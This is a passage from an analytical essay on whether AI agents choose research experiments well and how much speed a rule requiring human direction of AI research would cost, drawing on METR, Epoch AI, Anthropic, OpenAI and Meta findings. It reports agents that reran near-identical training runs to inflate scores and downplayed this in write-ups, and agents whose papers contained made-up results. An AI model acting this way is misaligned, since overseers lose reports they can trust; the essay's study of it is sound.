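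$$0.64w+0.20(1-w)$$

of all comparisons. This is more than half only if $w$ is above 68%. If researchers go astray a quarter of the time, the model wins just 31% of comparisons, and handing it every next step would probably make the research worse. Real sessions also contain many middling choices, which neither sample covers, so this is only a rough guide.

The judging makes the results more uncertain, because nobody tested the models' suggestions, while the judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out. That hindsight probably helped the models where the researcher had chosen badly and hurt them where the researcher had chosen well. With so few moments, each percentage also has a margin of error of about seven to nine points.

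Win rates also don't measure how much each choice is worth. A suggestion that saves a researcher a wasted afternoon may outweigh others that are slightly worse than a good plan. A researcher who can tell which option is better can ask the model for a second opinion and use it only when it improves on her own plan.

Claude can also choose experiments well throughout a whole investigation when the goal is clear. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. Each test had a clear result, because a job either crashed or kept running.

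### When people supply the score

AI systems have done best against researchers in Anthropic's project on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's score on its own and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model scored 80, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents more than 79.

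The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth as much. So the result reflects both the quality of the agents' choices and the number of experiments they could run. A laboratory benefits from both, but only the quality of the choices bears on whether AI has better research taste.

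People also made some of the important choices, since they set the problem and the scoring. Anthropic calls setting the direction their only meaningful role. The winning method transferred poorly to production-scale models, possibly because 800 hours of search against a single score can find methods that suit the particular models tested. Somebody still had to decide whether the method deserved a larger trial, and its 97% score was a poor guide to that decision.

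Agents do even better when they are scored on how fast a program runs. Mythos Preview made Anthropic's small training program run about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting program can be improved.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the public competition where the Muon method cut training time by 21%, people and agents work towards the same score. In April 2026, a research update in METR's *Notes* classified the human and agent contributions to it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list a later report by the company Prime Intellect that agents beat its human baseline by searching automatically through training configurations. But Muon was a human idea, and the improvements from AI systems that Cunningham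 and Shetty cite were far smaller. Agents can try many settings, but those settings may not include a new kind of training method.

### Trying to match a human invention

Agents can still do badly when people give them a clear score to improve. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that researchers recently discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were asked to improve on a strong existing method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of training-chip time and no internet access.

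Epoch AI compared Sol's and Fable 5's results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules. That gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the existing method.

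Both models overstated their success. They reran almost identical training runs so that some would score better by chance. If a score has a standard deviation of one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

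Someone has to decide from the write-ups which ideas should get more chips, and a laboratory that trusted these reports would have scaled up methods that barely worked. Owen and Bye had to check each result, and this checking takes up much of the human time that agents are supposed to save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO during training, so they didn't have to invent it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it never named the method. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Neither model fully matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Fable 5.1's decision to abandon SDPO was also a poor one, since researchers had already made the method work.

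The test compared the models with SDPO, a single human idea that succeeded. The models fell well short of it, but most researchers who tried to beat a strong method with 3,000 chip-hours would probably fail too, so the result does not show how the models compare with an average researcher. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score may understate what the company's models can do.

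Both problems had a score, but the number of attempts probably helps explain why agents did so well on the supervision problem and so badly here. An agent can make up for mediocre choices by testing hundreds of them, but only if each test takes little compute. If each training run took 50 chip-hours, 3,000 chip-hours would allow only 60 runs, whereas Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to its small model in two days. People had also already improved the starting method a good deal, so fewer easy gains were left.

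Public records of discoveries are similarly uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that discovery has sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results. It finds no dramatic acceleration for optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms, even though a computer can usually measure whether an algorithm got faster. Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, as METR points out, and optimisations have obvious commercial value.

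### Questions without a score

Researchers do much of their direction-setting before they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this part of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

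They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and access to chips for experiments.

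The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changing data 1 out of 6.

The agents' opening ideas were reasonable, and the authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents' problems began once they had results. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It ran a fair comparison with a rival method only after an AI reviewer had rejected its draft, and the comparison overturned the draft's main claim. A researcher with good taste would probably have run that comparison first.

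The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but it stopped looking for approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents gave up on ideas after small tests, mostly with artificial or hand-picked data. Small tests often miss real effects. If a good idea has a 30% chance of passing such a test, dropping every idea after one failure will discard seven in ten good ideas. The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

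More feedback didn't help. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which accepted none of them over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have restarted with a fresh copy of themselves that knew nothing of the failed approach, but rarely did. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

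Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better at finding a real dataset to work with. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. Opus 4.8 had stopped exploring too early, whereas Sol continued until it could no longer afford to test its best candidate properly.

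Other evidence suggests that agents generally quit too early and struggle to learn from results. On a benchmark for the later stages of training, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it quit before its time ran out. In an Epoch AI experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned, but didn't improve. If people acquire research taste by watching what works, failing to learn from results is a serious weakness. These problems may still be easier to fix than a lack of ideas, since a developer can at least train a model to use its whole budget.

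The shadow evaluations covered only two papers, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this, and they have published the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check their interpretation. The agents had six days, while the original authors had months and far more chip time, and the study did not test a person under the same six-day limit. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed much, because the agents left resources unused and the graders objected mainly to the agents' judgement.

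### Whether the agents needed more chips

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether compute was holding agents back in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. Their system, ResearchArena, let agents choose research ideas in 13 areas of computer science, run the experiments and write the papers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code each made three attempts in every area. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

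Weak experiments were the biggest problem. About half the papers had too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run of a test whose results vary by chance. In about a quarter, the agent didn't run the experiments it had planned. Some agents also made results up. The numbers or methods in the paper didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

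Zhang and colleagues then had Codex repeat its work in the eight areas that need graphics chips, this time on much more powerful hardware. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the agent's ability to design experiments, rather than compute, was the limit.

This is consistent with the argument that compute sets the pace at leading laboratories. Chips limit a laboratory that has more good experiments than it can run. These agents had too few good experiments to use the chips they already had. If a laboratory let them set its research direction, the choice of experiments, rather than chips, could become its bottleneck.

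But Codex may have been the wrong agent for the rerun. It ran too few experiments in 42% of its papers in areas that need graphics chips and in 40% of the others, so hardware seems to have made little difference to it from the start. Claude Code's figures were 33% and 13%, which suggests better chips might have helped it more.

ResearchArena also gives reason to doubt that AI reviewers can teach agents to choose better experiments. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, about the same as human submissions to a top conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85 points. The paper-only reviewer scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while the gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected bad papers but were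 not tested on good ones.

When an agent picks its own question and produces a bad paper, the cause may be a bad idea, bad execution or both. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which presents a benchmark of open research problems, avoids this ambiguity by taking the direction from a human scientist and testing only how well agents carry it out. A test of only how well agents choose experiments would have skilled people carry out the experiments that agents choose.

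### How often people still step in

Tests outside the laboratories leave out the help that agents get in everyday use. OpenAI used an automated classifier to examine the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. Success rates rose at several levels of difficulty, but people still had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and more complex tasks needed more steering.

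People had already chosen these tasks, so the agents needed help even after the main decision about direction. An intervention may change the direction of the work, but it may also make a small correction or supply missing information. The figure also can't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without intervention.

OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often, including on the most open-ended tasks.

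### Faster progress on execution than on judgement

AI systems choose experiments well when people have given them a score that is quick to measure and still easy to improve, but badly when they have to decide what would count as success or whether a disappointing result should end a line of work. A laboratory that wanted the best choices today would let agents pick most experiments within projects that have such a score and have people choose the projects.

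METR found the same split in November 2026, in its capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. The length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. But METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

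Designing an evaluation is similar to choosing an experiment, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. Training is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer immediately, but a laboratory may need months to learn whether a research direction was good.

There is little evidence on how fast judgement itself is improving. Only one of these measures of choice, Anthropic's next-step test, has a published trend. The best model's win rate on it rose by 13 points in five months. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but another Claude judged those sessions and a person had set the goal in each. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have done. If agents kept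 gaining on people at roughly these rates, results from mid-2026 would be out of date within a year.

Progress on real work may be slower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time with newer figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, so an estimate of 33 hours would correspond to about one hour of OpenAI's own research work. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's measure predicted. Naam's explanation is that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks.

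## How fast research moves where people still set the direction

Leading AI laboratories already work much as an autonomy rule would require. Agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people decide which projects to start, which results to believe and which ideas to scale up. If human direction severely limited the pace of research, this help from AI should have sped the laboratories up very little. Their recent progress is therefore a test of how much human direction slows research.

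The test is only partial because no laboratory has handed direction over to AI entirely, which leaves nothing to compare with research that people direct. People have also let AI make some of the smaller choices, and by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team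 never asked to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of the number and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's. A model could improve twice as fast on tasks that people can grade without improving any faster at choosing experiments.

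The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The benchmark estimate

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

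That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. As Brinsa explains, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. An index that combines many benchmarks also needs an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark may take much more ability than going from 45% to 55%, and the assumption determines how much more. METR tried several alternatives, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

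| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Months of earlier progress made in the last 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 13 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 35 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison unfair to its recent models and support the higher figure.

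Mowshowitz notes that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9, and made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. METR dated each internal model to the day most employees got access to it.

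Two other problems are harder to fix. Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a time before late 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may be a return to a normal pace. Its models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so a better model has less room to score higher.

### How much of the gain came from AI

The extra speed is evidence of how well AI-assisted research works under human direction only if it came from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

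The public part of METR's reasoning is mostly a process of elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic also told METR that some experiments were never run in the past because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now test many more ideas. This kind of gain doesn't require AI to choose the experiments, because it comes from researchers dropping fewer of their own ideas for lack of time to write the code. It also makes choosing well less important, at least for small tests, because a laboratory that can try most of its ideas loses less by ranking them badly.

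Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's other reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has proposed an explanation that doesn't involve coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had just arrived. Epoch AI likewise finds a clear acceleration in several measures at about that time. But the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores stayed on their old trend until late 2025, then began to rise faster by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding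 agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's faster pace persisted, but that doesn't count against this alternative, because OpenAI's did too. The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If a new training method is the cause, a company's progress should settle at the new rate, because it can adopt the method only once. If better AI is the cause, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve.

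Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips. If it did, AI's share would be lower. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is different from the compute used to test ideas. If research compute grew in proportion to the speed-up that researchers got from AI, labour would contribute 55% of the combined gain from labour and compute under Greenblatt's weights. AI's direct help would then account for 44%, which is 55% of METR's 80%.

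The difference matters a good deal. The table takes METR's 1.9 as given and shows what each share implies about the help AI gives with the same chips:

| AI's share of the extra speed | Pace without AI's help | How much AI multiplies the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 44% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| None | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Even on METR's own attribution, then, AI under human direction has made progress about 1.6 times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

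### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, though many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

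Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottleneck details are the biggest loss for the question of human direction. Records of what researchers were waiting for, and how long, would show directly whether people or chips were holding projects up. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR reached a conclusion. That check might have helped settle how much of the acceleration came from extra chips for capabilities research.

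Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR's team saw all of it and still settled on a factor of about two. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. So the evidence probably didn't settle the matter even for the people who saw it.

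An earlier disagreement shows how much can depend on what a company publishes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

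Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold, which the company crosses if its progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

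The policy's test concerns how fast progress is and what causes it, so Anthropic could meet the test even if people still made every important decision. In May, METR (2026) criticised the argument in the company's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed research up substantially before fully automating it.

### Faster work and faster progress

Anthropic's employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A staff survey in April had suggested a factor of four.

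These figures are weak evidence. METR treated the emoji polls as very loose, and its May review found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, its framing may have influenced the answers, and METR's earlier research had shown that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even if the polls were right, 12 times faster labour would make overall progress about three times as fast by the method Greenblatt used for the April survey. That is at the top of the range METR considered plausible. Delays from human choice aren't needed to explain this gap, because the method already assumes that experiments need chips and that larger training runs account for part of progress. So a huge gain in personal productivity with a modest gain in overall progress isn't evidence that human decisions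 are slowing research.

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents than about the results. Until June, the agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. In mid-August, they reached 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

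Help from agents clearly removed some delays. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. A researcher who can fix a failed run with an agent's help no longer has to wait for a colleague. But these were delays in getting technical help, and removing them doesn't show whether researchers were also slow to decide which experiments to run.

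August's record number of experiments per active experimenter is hard to interpret, because OpenAI's compute had also grown, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. The company publishes neither the number of experiments per chip nor what the experiments yielded. If researchers ran twice as many experiments but learned half as much from each, research would move no faster.

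High-level planning is only a very small part of what OpenAI's agents write, but counting words probably understates how much the agents influence the company's priorities. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next project may run to thousands of lines. An agent that analyses a result and recommends a larger run can also affect the direction of research, even though OpenAI would count its work as analysis.

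OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks, but its staff broadly feel that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

### No significant acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

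AI can make coding several times faster while the end-to-end process, from idea to finished model, hardly speeds up. The two findings alone can't show whether people or chips hold up the work once the code is finished.

The contrast with Anthropic may also be smaller than it looks. A company whose research went 1.2 times as fast could reasonably call that speedup insignificant, and 1.2 is within the range of METR's alternative analyses. Or the difference may be real, because one laboratory has better models, uses them more, or started from a slower pace. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google DeepMind hasn't sped up much, something other than human direction must explain the difference, since people set the direction at both.

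### What a doubling implies about human direction

Research at Anthropic has sped up while people made the main decisions, so human direction doesn't prevent acceleration. Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on how much of the original time went to steps that AI hasn't sped up. If steps follow one after another, those steps took at most about 62% of the time if AI has multiplied the pace by 1.6, and at most about 77% if it has multiplied it by only 1.3. They include waiting for experiments as well as human direction.

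The measured speed-up can't show which of the two takes longer. Imagine two laboratories that each used to need 100 days for a project. AI now does 65 days' worth of the work in 15 days at both, and the other 35 days haven't changed:

| | Laboratory short of chips | Laboratory short of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human direction | 5 days | 30 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 30 days | 5 days |
| Everything else, with AI | 15 days | 15 days |
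| Total with people directing | 50 days | 50 days |
| Total if AI directs equally well | 46 days | 27 days |
| Cost of keeping people | 1.08 | 1.86 |

An outside evaluator would find that both laboratories had exactly doubled their pace. Yet handing direction to AI would save the first only four days and the second 23. (The last two rows assume that AI speeds up direction by the same factor as the other work.)

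The doubling also does little to weaken the view that compute sets the pace. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Forethought's Tom Davidson argues that it counts only against the most extreme version, in which extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. In the more moderate versions he finds plausible, compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Anthropic may be far below that cap. He also thinks some important algorithms may show their value only at new scales of training. If so, progress could slow sharply if training runs stopped growing, however good the researchers were.

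Whether the acceleration continues would be more informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both imaginary laboratories would already be close to their limit of 2.9 times their original pace, which the unchanged 35 days impose. If METR is right, the steps that AI can't shorten either make up a smaller share of the work at Anthropic than in these laboratories, or their share is still shrinking. That would be mild evidence against the view that people or chips are about to stop the acceleration. But METR isn't confident about this finding, and outsiders can't examine its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

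A forecast for Anthropic also can't be assumed to hold for a laboratory under an autonomy rule. Anthropic is quickly handing decisions to AI, and METR may see no bottleneck ahead partly because people will be making fewer of them. Even the doubling so far didn't happen under strictly human direction. People directed nearly everything until February 2026, but METR thinks that for much of that time factors other than AI explained a good part of the extra speed. By October, when METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, Claude was already leading a substantial share of the work. A rule that required people to make the smaller decisions too might not have allowed the same speed-up.

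## What a rule requiring human choice would cost in speed

An autonomy rule can require people to make many choices or few. Under goal-setting, a person decides what the research should achieve, and AI systems pick all the experiments. Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones worked roughly this way. Under batch approval, agents propose experiments and a person accepts or rejects many at a time. Under run-by-run choice, a person picks every experiment.

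Existing proposals don't specify which of these forms of human choice they would require. IDAIS's demand for human approval and assistance would probably allow batch approval, and a company could argue that a person who sets the goal has provided both. Chan and colleagues think governments may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. Their proposed measures include a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval and a survey of how AI took part in high-stakes decisions such as ranking research agendas. Both would help an inspector work out which form a company follows.

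### The time lost to waiting

Suppose a person takes 12 hours to make a choice, mostly because results often arrive when nobody is at work. If each run takes 72 hours and is chosen separately, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 17%, to 84 hours. If each run takes half an hour, the same wait makes the cycle 12.5 hours, which is 25 times as long as the run alone. But if the person approves 100 half-hour runs at once, one 12-hour wait adds only 24% to the 50 hours of running.

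In general, if each decision takes a time $d$, each run takes a time $w$, and a person approves $n$ runs that then go one after another, the work takes

$$1+\frac{d}{nw}$$

times as long as it would without the wait. With $d$ at 12 hours:

| Length of a run | Person picks each run | Person approves 10 at once | Person approves 100 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| 14 hours | 1.86 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
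| 72 hours | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Goal-setting is like approving an enormous batch. If one decision covers a thousand half-hour runs, the wait adds 2.4%.

The 12-hour wait is an assumption, and a laboratory can shorten it by having people work in shifts. In SyFI TraceLab's data, the median reply time of about 86 seconds would add 5% to a half-hour run, but the average of around 40 minutes would more than double the cycle time.

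*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta whose agents test changes to the company's recommendation models. A research cycle often takes three to seven days, and most of that is training time, which the agents can't shorten. When people stay involved, they choose the ideas and review the implementation, and the agents do the rest. A researcher then spends minutes on each idea instead of hours or days, and can cover more than a dozen ideas with the attention that one used to need.

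Meta's researchers can also switch these human checks off. That would save little time, since the training would still take days, and Li and colleagues warn that the system might then use its chips on weaker ideas. They prefer to switch the checks off only for low-risk ideas on models that the system already has plenty of information about. A review that takes minutes can still delay an idea by hours if the researcher is asleep, but Meta runs several ideas in parallel, so the others can continue.

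Waiting for a person to choose each experiment slows research proportionally more when runs are short. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) compares two systems whose costs per experiment differ by orders of magnitude. In the more expensive system, each iteration takes 9 to 19 hours, so a 12-hour wait before each would make the cycle 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. An automatic checker reads the code before it runs, because a bug can waste many hours. The cheaper system tries a change and automatically undoes it if the results get worse. Requiring a person to choose every run would therefore slow the cheaper system more, even though a bad experiment there wastes less time.

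### A queue of approved runs

A queue of approved experiments keeps the chips running while people consider the next batch. As long as they finish before the queue runs out, their decisions leave no chips idle.

The queue may have to be very long, though. The 24% figure is for 100 half-hour runs done one after another. A laboratory with 100 machines would finish them in half an hour, and the machines would then sit idle until the next approval. To cover a 12-hour wait, the laboratory would need 24 approved runs per machine, or 2,400 in total.

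Someone also has to consider each run. The 100 machines can complete 4,800 half-hour runs a day. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the laboratory needs 100 people who do nothing else for eight hours a day. With 72-hour runs, the same machines need about 33 decisions a day, which one person can make in under six hours. So having a person choose every run is practical for long experiments, but for short ones it would take a large staff even if decisions were never delayed overnight.

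A full queue also means that people choose experiments using older results. The last of the 24 runs on each machine starts 11.5 hours after the first, but the person chose it without seeing the results of the other 23. How much this slows research depends on how much each result should change the next choice. If the runs test 24 unrelated ideas, it barely slows research.

In a search for a fault, it can cost a lot. Suppose that one of 128 successive code changes has made training crash, and a half-hour test shows whether the fault is present in a given version. Someone who sees each result before picking the next test can halve the remaining possibilities every time and find the fault in seven tests. Someone who must pick all the tests in advance needs 127. If a person takes 12 hours to approve each round, and the tests within a round run at the same time, the choices look like this:

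| Who chooses | Tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Person, all tests in one round | 127 | 12.5 |
| Person, two rounds | 21 | 25 |
| Person, one test at a time | 7 | 87.5 |
| AI, one test at a time | 7 | 3.5 |

Batch approval recovers lost time but uses more compute, so it is worthwhile for a laboratory with idle chips but not for one that is short of them.

The person could also approve a procedure instead of a list, such as repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half without the fault. The search would then take seven tests and 15.5 hours, including the 12-hour wait. Most research has no procedure this clear. If the agent has to judge what each result means before it can pick the next experiment, approving the procedure amounts to goal-setting.

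Meta's system had this kind of problem when the company changed the baseline model for its experiments. Six ideas in a row that had improved the old baseline failed on the new one. The agent worked out that the new baseline already captured the information these ideas had added, and it switched to ideas designed for the new baseline. If people had approved a long queue of retests of old ideas before the first failures came in, the machines would have kept running them until someone checked the results.

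### When the machines choose better

Requiring people to choose experiments does not lower the experiments' quality as long as people choose better than AI does. The rule can even raise quality, because competition might otherwise push a laboratory to hand the choice to AI too early. People do still seem to choose better where there is no clear score.

*AutoResearchClaw* gives some evidence that a few well-placed human decisions improve automated research. It tested its system on ten small machine-learning topics with different amounts of human guidance, and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with 5 counting as acceptable.

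| Human guidance | Average score of valid papers | Topics with an acceptable paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 2 of 10 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 5.03 | 5 of 10 |
| Six important decisions | 7.27 | 7 of 10 |
| Every stage | 5.19 | 5 of 10 |

On one topic, the unguided system compared eight ways of testing a model and wrote a paper even though all eight gave identical results, which made the comparison useless. The guided version had instructions to check that the methods produced different results, and its paper scored 8, compared with 4 for the unguided paper.

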